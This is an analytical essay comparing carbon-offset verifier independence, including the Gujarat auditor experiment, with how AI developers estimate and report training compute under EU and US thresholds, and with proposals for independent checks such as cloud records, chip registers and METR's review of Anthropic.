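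Those results include how many of a verifier's submissions Verra approved or returned under each methodology. According to Verra's *VVB Performance Monitoring Program*, the broader tables by project category omit verifiers that fell below Verra's benchmark as well as those with no reviews to score, so a missing name could mean either. The published measures also don't include how often a verifier turned down a developer's claim, which a buyer worried about leniency would most want to know.

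### Do verifiers catch inflated claims?

Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argue in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that verifiers cannot guarantee that credits are sound. They looked at 95 Verra projects that earlier research or reporting had identified as over-credited. According to their account in *Caveat emptor* (REDD-Monitor), 21 of the 33 verifiers that Verra had approved had taken part in the 305 audits of those projects.

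These projects were chosen because they were over-credited, to find out whether a handful of verifiers had audited them all. The result is good evidence that the failures were widespread. It can't show what share of inflated claims verifiers catch, because a claim that a verifier stopped would never have entered the sample. Nor can it show that client payment caused the failures, because there was no comparison group of verifiers hired by someone other than the client.

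Verra's *Beyond the Headlines* replies that four verifiers handled most of the faulty validations, but 21 could still have been involved. The concentration also doesn't show that the four were unusually careless, because a few firms may do most of the work in the market. According to ICVCM, ten firms carried out about 99% of verifications in the Clean Development Mechanism in a recent reporting period.

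Verra also attributes the excess to other causes, including alleged fraud at the stove developer C-Quest Capital and Verra's own outdated forest methodologies. The forest explanation has merit, because a verifier has no grounds to refuse a baseline that forecasts steep deforestation if the approved methodology allows it. Independent verifiers would therefore probably have passed many of the old REDD+ baselines too.

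But verifiers have to make judgements as well as apply fixed rules. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds*, 2025). Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) describes how verifiers accepted that large wind and hydropower projects in China needed income from credits, although many already had state-backed finance and the country had renewable energy mandates. Giles and Coglianese argue that people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their client's favour, often without realising it, so even an honest verifier can be too generous.

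Verra acknowledges that its own reviews frequently find problems in claims that verifiers have already approved, and that it then refuses or reduces the credits. This is the most direct evidence that verifiers miss errors, but Verra gives no total for the credits it removed this way. The ICVCM's expert group wants programmes to track large gaps between what verifiers approve and what programmes accept, which would help measure how much verifiers miss.

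### The experiment in Gujarat

Better evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who was supposed to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the regulator.

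The sample was all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that the researchers judged subject to this rule. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, then about $900, from a pool of money raised for the study. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
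- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Towards the end, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system. The table compares the share of readings within the legal limit in the auditors' results and in these repeat readings, or back-checks. The percentages follow from the paper's regression estimates.

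| Readings within the limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The gap under the old system was even wider for particulates, a form of air pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit, while back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

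Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of that difference, and capping the most extreme readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reductions were mainly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly.

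Duflo and her colleagues tested the four parts together, so they can't say how much of the effect came from independence. The sample was too small to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. A plant could bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

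The evidence on the new system's individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution under the system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, after allowing for the trend. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The failure of Gujarat's old audit system matters for carbon markets too. The state recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. False reporting was common even though that rotation limit is stricter than ACR's. Enforcement was weak because the regulator distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them, but formal accreditation and rotation were clearly not enough to keep reports accurate.

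### What someone could back-check in a carbon project

In Gujarat, a second team could repeat an auditor's reading about ten days later. A baseline forecast can't be checked this way, so changing how verifiers are paid would do little about one that was made in good faith but turns out to be wrong.

Payment reform could do more for the numbers that developers still supply under VM0048. A second team can measure trees in the same sample plots or examine the same satellite images for clearing. For cookstove projects, the team can visit a random sample of homes. Suppose a developer reports that 90% of households use their stoves, and the second team finds that 60% do. If credits are proportional to use, the developer has claimed 50% more credits than it should have. Baseline reform and payment reform therefore address different errors, and a project can need both.

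The other difficulty is who would run the system. The researchers in Gujarat had no stake in whether a plant passed. A crediting programme that assigned verifiers would still earn more when it issued more credits, so it might favour lenient verifiers. Random assignment would reduce that risk, but the programme would still decide which firms were in the pool.

### The defence of client payment

Verra argues that the party seeking certification normally pays for the audit, as in finance and food safety, and asks who else would. In its view, oversight matters more than who pays. Verifiers need accreditation under international standards, and Verra's staff check their work. Verra suspended four verifiers involved in 37 rice projects.

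These safeguards help, and the suspensions put some pressure on verifiers. But accreditation mainly tests a firm's staff and procedures, and the accrediting body watches only a sample of the firm's audits. Clients pay their auditors in other industries too, which creates the same conflict of interest there, so those industries don't show that the practice is harmless. Someone else could choose the verifier while the developer still paid, for example through a standard charge into a common fund.

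A stronger objection to fixed fees is that some audits cost more than others. Verra says that projects vary too much for a standard fee, so developers and verifiers have to negotiate. The ICVCM's group agreed that fixed fees could leave complicated audits short of staff. But negotiated fees can also be too low to cover the work, as they were in Gujarat, where plants often paid less than the measurements cost. A programme could instead set fees by project type, size and location. The group made a similar proposal for guidelines on how many days an audit should take.

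Liability gives verifiers a reason to be careful only if they have to pay for their mistakes, and programmes treat such mistakes inconsistently. The group proposed that verifiers share responsibility for severe over-issuance, including by making restitution, unless the methodology caused it. It also warned that potential liability on a large project could far exceed the audit fee. Heavy penalties could drive firms out of a market already short of auditors. A 2025 ICVCM review of 14 programmes found only about 80 approved verifiers, and the shortage is especially severe in sub-Saharan Africa.

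That shortage would also make random assignment harder, since the pool must contain several firms qualified for each kind of project. Higher fees might help. In Gujarat, auditors offered to audit more plants than the new system covered, probably in part because it paid better.

The International Association of Validation and Verification Bodies, which represents verifiers, offers a different defence, that verifiers check whether a project follows the rules, while the programme is responsible for the credits it issues. This describes the job fairly, but as Giles and Coglianese reply, it undercuts the market's claim that audits guarantee the credits are real.

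### Proposals for assigned verifiers

Transparency International U.S., an anti-corruption group, wants to stop project developers from choosing and paying their own verifiers. It suggests selecting verifiers at random from a qualified pool, publishing failed verifications, and imposing professional sanctions on firms that repeatedly approve over-credited projects.

The ICVCM's group discussed having programmes pay verifiers directly but made no recommendation. It noted that changing who pays would not by itself remove conflicts of interest. Some participants suggested that a neutral third party could control the payments. The group included Verra, Gold Standard, several verifiers and the developer Wildlife Works, all of which do business under the present arrangement. Its report doesn't show whether that influenced the outcome.

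It recommended smaller changes instead:

- Developers would pay much of the fee before the verifier reaches a conclusion, and no part of it could depend on a favourable one.
- A firm could not advise and audit the same client, even through an affiliate.
- Individual auditors would rotate as well as firms.
- A developer could not change verifier while the first one's findings remained unresolved.

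Paying early would stop a developer from withholding money after a bad result, and the last rule would make it harder to seek a more favorable opinion from another verifier during an audit. Rotation would limit how much a verifier could earn from one client. But developers would still choose their verifiers, so none of these measures would stop a lenient firm from attracting other developers. The ICVCM has not committed to adopting any of them.

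### Rating agencies

Buyers who distrust verifiers can turn to rating agencies, but an agency's independence also depends on who pays it. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake. Carbon ratings could face the same pressure if developers pay for them, and less of it if buyers do.

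Agencies can also earn money from developers in other ways. Sylvera, for example, is a vetted data provider for tree-planting projects under VM0047. If it rates a project that uses its data, it is grading a calculation it helped produce.

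## Who works out the training compute figures that AI developers report?

AI developers work out the figures themselves, mostly by methods they choose. The figures matter because several laws place extra duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of compute. A developer close to one of those thresholds gains from a low estimate, whereas carbon projects gained from high estimates of their emissions benefits.

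### Why laws use compute

Lawmakers want the extra duties to apply to the most capable models, but capability is hard to define, and nobody can test it before a model exists. Training compute is easier to know in advance, because developers have to reserve chips before they start. It also combines a model's size and the amount of data it learns from in a single number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe compute as an imperfect proxy for capability but the most suitable measure for now.

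Training compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations. Above that, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattack. A developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact.

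A lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model that generates language, images or video counts as general-purpose at all.

### What the EU asks for

The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate meets the threshold, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, the developer must track the model's compute during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

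In the notification, developers give the compute to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they send the notification through a confidential platform, so the public doesn't see the figure. No outside auditor has to confirm the figure before they send it.

The Commission's AI Office can check the figure afterwards. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate models before release and restrict access to the market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Failing to notify can itself lead to a fine.

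The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

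The threshold may be out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no new threshold in its summary of the EU's July amendments to the Act.

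### What the American laws ask for

The first American reporting rule came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no similar federal rule has replaced it.

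The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold ten times the EU's, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or started to. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law does not require the report to state how much compute was used to train the model.

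New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition of a frontier model and the same list of contents for the transparency report. Large developers must also file a statement, mainly about their ownership and contacts, with a new state office every two years. The office may add reporting requirements, so New York could ask for compute figures later without a new law.

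Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The amendment also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

The developer makes the calculation under all four sets of rules.

| Rules | Threshold | What the developer discloses about compute | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
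| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The figure and the method, in confidence | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | No figure | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | No figure required so far | Attorney General; state office for the ownership statement | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
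| US executive order (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 | Training plans, and the power of large clusters | Commerce Department | None in the order itself |

A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The state penalties apply only to large developers. Neither state lists a wrong compute figure as a violation. However, a large developer that wrongly placed its model below the threshold could owe a penalty for failing to publish the required documents.

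### Estimating from the size of the model

One standard method uses the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.08 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

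The developer knows both numbers, so this estimate can be very accurate for a simple design. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 30 billion parameters per token, the true compute would be closer to 1.08 × 10^24, and putting all 300 billion into the formula would overstate it tenfold.

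### Estimating from the chips

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak used × time

Chips never sustain their peak speed for a whole training run, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The share of peak speed they achieve is called utilisation.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds). At full speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^25 operations.

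| Utilisation | Training compute | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.04 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 35% | 0.91 × 10^25 | No |

The dividing line is 38.6%. If two developers have bought the same chips for the same month, one who expects 40% has to notify before training starts and one who expects 35% does not.

The Commission lets developers use any method, as long as they judge the result to be accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Both estimates in the table could meet that standard. If the developer calculates 0.91 × 10^25, the true figure could be as high as 1.18 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. Any estimate between about 0.77 × 10^25 and the threshold could belong to a model that is above the threshold.

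The margin makes sense for a forecast, and developers have to document their assumptions. Once training starts, they can measure utilisation instead of guessing it, and the duty to keep monitoring should then lead them to correct an estimate that was too low. At 35%, the model in the example would also cross the threshold if training ran for just over three more days. But a developer whose own count stays below the threshold doesn't notify the Commission, which might therefore never see the calculation.

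Utilisation matters much less for models far from the threshold. With 200,000 of the same chips, the developer would pass 10^25 FLOP at any utilisation above 2%.

### What counts as training

Developers also need to know which operations to include. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples of what to leave out.

| Question | Counts | Doesn't count |
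|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data (training data made by AI) | Generating data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Distillation (training one model to imitate another) | Training the new model | Training the model it imitates |
| Later training stages | Fine-tuning and any other updates to the model's parameters, even after release | Training separate models that score its answers |
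| Discarded runs | None, if they contribute nothing to the final model | Experiments that only taught the staff something |
| Testing | None | Evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave |

The rule on synthetic data prevents developers from counting compute only for the samples they keep. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. If the whole experiment fails and the developer uses none of the data, it can leave out the compute used to generate it.

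Distillation leaves a larger gap. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on a large model, then 0.6 × 10^25 on a smaller one trained on the larger model's answers. The smaller model is below the threshold, although much of its ability may come from the larger one. If the developer sells both, it must still notify the Commission about the larger model. If it sells only the smaller one, the Commission would have to rely on its power to classify models by capability or impact.

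Some of the exclusions also affect the chip-based estimate. To save memory, chips often discard intermediate results during training and recalculate them later. The Commission doesn't count this repeated work, so a developer who included it when calculating utilisation would overstate the total.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May. The company often can't find out how much compute the original training used. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company can instead use a third of the EU threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

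The American definitions are much shorter. In both states, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification. The definitions don't mention synthetic data, distillation or discarded runs, and they give no formula or margin of error. Two developers that did the same work could therefore report different totals because they interpreted the definition differently.

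### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can use the same two formulas if the developer publishes the inputs. Meta published them in 2024 for the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the total Meta reported. But in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

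When developers disclose only some of the inputs, a wide range of compute figures remains possible. The Commission worked out the compute of eight smaller models to help set its lower threshold. For two of them it had the chip-hours but not the utilisation, so it assumed 50%. One of the two had used 370,000 chip-hours. At 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but at 35% it would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

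Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, estimates training compute for many more models. When a developer has published little, Epoch AI may have to infer compute from reports about the hardware or from how well the model performs on tests. It grades its estimates by confidence. Those in the best grade should be within a factor of about three of the true figure, and those in the most speculative grade within a factor of about 30.

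When a best-grade estimate is 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 0.33 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25. That is precise enough to tell a very large model from a small one, but far too imprecise to choose between the two possible answers in the example with 10,000 chips, which differ by only 14%.

The same uncertainty affects counts of models. According to The Stack, when the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that had reached the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP and another 126, almost two-fifths of the total, that might have reached it.

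In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examine both estimation methods. According to the study's summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, compute is difficult to estimate for complex designs, and standard methods are needed. The summary also distinguishes verifying training runs that developers have declared from verifying runs they have not. A regulator can ask for the chip records behind the figure for a declared run, but it first has to find out that an undeclared run took place.

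## Would independent estimates make compute reports more reliable?

A regulator could check a compute figure more directly than anyone can check a forest baseline, because the training took place and left records. If a developer declares a run and hands over those records, an independent estimate could be very accurate. Without the records, outsiders can often estimate how many chips a company has, but seldom how it used them. The comparison between carbon and compute is an analogy, not a research finding, and some carbon reforms carry over much better than others.

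### How a compute figure differs from a baseline

Training compute is a count of operations that chips performed, whereas a baseline can't be observed. A second team could compare the developer's logs, electricity meter readings and any bills for rented chips from the same run, much as engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated auditors' pollution readings. Independence should therefore help more with compute than with baselines, where even a neutral forecaster has to guess about beef prices.

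Unlike carbon project developers, AI developers have an incentive to underestimate, so a cautious rule for compute has to push the figure up. A project developer must register its forest to get paid, but an AI developer may gain most by never declaring a run. Erben and colleagues treat under-reporting and non-declaration as separate problems. Only under-reporting has a close equivalent in carbon markets.

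Even if an outside estimator's errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they can end up favouring developers, as such errors do when forest projects choose whether to enrol. Suppose the estimator puts one model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure is 0.8 × 10^25. The developer will appeal and produce its logs to show that the model is below the EU threshold of 10^25, and the estimate will be corrected. If the estimator makes the opposite mistake with another model, that developer has no reason to appeal, so the underestimate stands.

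Secrecy is the biggest obstacle to independent estimates of compute. Satellites photograph every forest, so academics could test REDD+ credits without permission, and their results helped set off the reforms. Satellite images don't show how long a company trained a model, so without the company's records, an academic team would struggle to detect even a twofold understatement of compute.

| Reform | What it would need | Who could do it | What the developer would still control |
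|---|---|---|---|
| Common rulebook | One definition of training and of an operation | Legislators or the EU's AI Office | All the inputs, and the calculation |
| Outside estimator | Cloud, chip or power records | A regulator, or a research group with access | Evidence of how hard the chips worked, and for which model |
| Fixed total | A register of large clusters and an account of their use | A regulator, with data from chipmakers and cloud companies | Which jobs it labels as training |
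| Cautious default | A presumed running time and utilisation | A regulator | The logs it offers to prove a lower figure |
| Checks afterwards | Saved copies of the model, with the code and data | A regulator or an accredited laboratory | What it saved, and whether it declared the run |

### One rulebook for everyone

The EU has a fairly detailed rulebook for counting compute, while California and New York have only short definitions. Erben and colleagues found no standard method that covers every model design and style of training. The work involved in one operation also varies with the chip's design and the precision of the numbers, so the unit itself is not fully uniform.

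A common rulebook would still matter less for compute than it did for forests. The choice of methodology and settings changed a forest baseline more than fourteenfold on average, whereas the two standard ways of estimating compute, one based on the chips and the other on the model's size, can differ by up to a factor of two. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both estimates. If the two differed by more than tenfold, or conflicted with something else the developer has disclosed, that would be evidence of non-compliance.

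That comparison should catch careless mistakes, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a company's own figures can't detect fraud. A developer that wants to hide half a run can halve the training time in one formula and the number of tokens in the other, and the two results will agree. Erben and colleagues also warn that any fixed definition gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but keep compute out of the count.

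### Records from cloud companies and power meters

Under VM0048, Verra's data service providers measure past deforestation without the developer's involvement. Cloud companies are the closest candidates for a similar role in compute. They own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and they already track each customer's use for billing.

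Erben and colleagues describe a system in which cloud companies would tell the regulator what type of work a customer ran and how large it was. A customer who holds tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks has probably trained a large model. To estimate the work's size, the cloud company could multiply the chips' peak speed by an assumed utilisation rate and the length of time the customer held them, or use records of data traffic between the chips. Both methods give only an upper limit for any one run, since the customer may have used some of the chips for something else.

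The legal obstacles are greater than the technical ones. It's unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission obtain this information from cloud companies, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. A developer could also split a run between several providers. Some developers, such as Google DeepMind, belong to the company that owns the chips, so the second source wouldn't be independent.

As a fallback, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud company for data to prove compliance. But developers with something to hide would be less likely to ask for it.

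Cloud companies also have their own interests. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic passed $360 million of its 2025 revenue to cloud partners that sell access to its models. A partner that earns more when those models sell well has little reason to expose them to extra regulation. Cloud companies probably face less pressure than carbon verifiers, because a developer can't move a huge cluster to a more obliging supplier as easily as a forest project can change auditors.

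Epoch AI's work shows how precisely an outsider can estimate a company's computing capacity. For the end of 2025, it converted the 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into computing capacity equal to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000.

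Much of the data behind these estimates still comes from interested parties. OpenAI supplied its own power figure. The main figure for Anthropic, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and Epoch AI allowed for a larger error because a rival might be biased. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity when measured by power, but 42% when measured by reported cloud spending for the year. Differences in timing, chip prices and accounting could explain the gap.

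These estimates also cover everything the companies do with their chips, including research and answering customers' questions, so they don't show how much compute went into any one model. An estimator would need power data for a particular cluster to work that out. Epoch AI assumes about 1.45 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 10,000 chips would use about 10.5 gigawatt-hours in 30 days.

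If the developer reports a 30-day run but the meter shows 14 gigawatt-hours, the chips probably ran for about 40 days. At 35% utilisation and a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second per chip, a 40-day run would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, while a 30-day run would fall below it. But a power meter can't reliably distinguish 35% utilisation from 40%, so a close case would still depend on the developer's logs.

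### A limit set by the number of chips

The losses in VM0048's risk map must add up to the jurisdiction's expected forest loss, which limits what all the projects together can claim. The equivalent limit for compute is the number of existing chips multiplied by the time they could have run. This total is more certain than a deforestation forecast because outsiders can tally chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold the equivalent of more than 13 million H100s by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped the equivalent of another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026.

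The world's total AI compute is too loose a check to catch a false report. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10% to 15% at the end of 2025, and the combined share of the five best-resourced developers at probably under half. An undeclared training run could easily fit within the remaining compute.

A separate estimate for each company would be more precise, but still not precise enough to check a large company's report. At 35% utilisation, OpenAI's estimated fleet could pass the EU threshold in about 2.3 hours and the American threshold in about 23, counting 8-bit operations as Epoch AI does. In 30 days, it could perform about 3.1 × 10^27 operations. If the company accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be enough to train a model at about three times the EU threshold. Epoch AI's estimate of the fleet's size has an uncertainty of more than 25%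 in each direction, which is too wide to reveal a 1% gap.

The limit works well for small companies. A firm with 300 chips of the kind in the earlier example can't reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, even if every chip runs nonstop at full speed. A regulator with a reliable register of chips and rentals could rule out most companies this way.

The largest developers would have to account for their chips job by job, which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) calls compute accounting. The hardware would produce a receipt for each job, and the developer would combine the receipts to show that none of its training runs exceeded a limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would confirm the declarations with technology that keeps model weights and other secrets hidden.

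Inspectors would have to check not only the jobs a developer labels as training, but also those labeled as inference (running a finished model) or as unrelated to AI, because a false label could conceal a training run. Some work would be hard to label even for an honest developer. A model that learns by trial and error generates huge numbers of answers during training, and that work looks much like serving customers. Whether it counts as training depends on what the developer did with the answers, so the developer would keep some influence over the total, as a carbon project's developer does over the emission factor under VM0048.

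### Presuming the higher figure

Article 6.4 rules lower a baseline when it is uncertain, but the same caution applied to compute would mean raising the estimate. A regulator could take the chips a developer reserved, presume that they ran for the whole period at 50% utilisation, and treat the model as above the threshold unless the developer proves otherwise. The Commission has already assumed 50% for two models whose utilisation it didn't know.

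For 10,000 chips over 30 days, the presumed total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that had measured 35% utilization could lower the figure to 0.91 × 10^25 by showing its logs. The presumption would let the regulator see borderline calculations like this one, which developers can now withhold. It would also address one-sided appeals, because the higher figure would stand if a developer stayed silent.

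A strict baseline can drive landowners out of a carbon scheme. AI developers can't opt out of a compulsory threshold, though they could keep a model out of the European market. The greater burden would fall on developers of smaller models, who would have to keep good logs or accept duties meant for larger models.

This reform needs no new hardware, but it would need a legal basis, since the duty to notify now depends on the developer's own estimate. It would not cover chips that the regulator doesn't know the developer has. The evidence for a lower figure would also come from the developer's own logs, which someone would have to check.

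### Going back over a finished run

Unlike an ex post baseline, a later check on compute needs no comparison group, because an inspector can repeat parts of the training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how the inspector would start from a saved copy of the half-trained model, repeat the next stretch with the same code and data, and compare a digital fingerprint of the result with the developer's. Choosing the stretches at random would make it risky to falsify any part of the record.

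Repeating a small part of a run need not cost much. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days use 7.2 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Anthropic paid $1.95 an hour in 2024 for the equivalent of one H100. At that price, the run would cost about $14 million, and repeating 1% of it would cost about $140,000.

Repeating the declared training can show that it produced the model, but can miss earlier compute that counts under the EU's rules, such as that used to generate synthetic samples the developer rejected. Proving that a developer trained, tested and released the same model is also technically difficult. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that one method of doing so, which uses a protected area of the chip, was one to four years away, and left open whether existing chips could be made secure enough.

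Signed records could make later checks easier, because a developer can't quietly rewrite them when an investigation begins. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes how a developer could sign a record of the code, the data versions, the type of chip, the start and end times, and a fingerprint of the training logs. The list leaves out the number of chips, which a compute calculation would also need. A signature shows that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, but not that the record was true, a distinction *Position* (2026) makes between integrity and truthfulness.

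To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Employees could also report violations through protected channels. Unusual performance would not prove that a developer hid a run, because the developer may have found a more efficient method or trained the model on a larger model's answers.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

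A recent case shows that the reliability of independent estimates depends heavily on the terms of access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

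In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

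The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer whose compute estimate fell just under a threshold could also leave out the uncertainty, and only someone with the private calculation would notice.

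METR's own estimate was much less precise than its reading of the private report. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. A compute total should be easier to estimate, because measuring a speedup has some of the same difficulty as setting a carbon-credit baseline, in that the answer depends on what counts as the normal pace.

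Readers can't check METR's work. Under the terms described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could only list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

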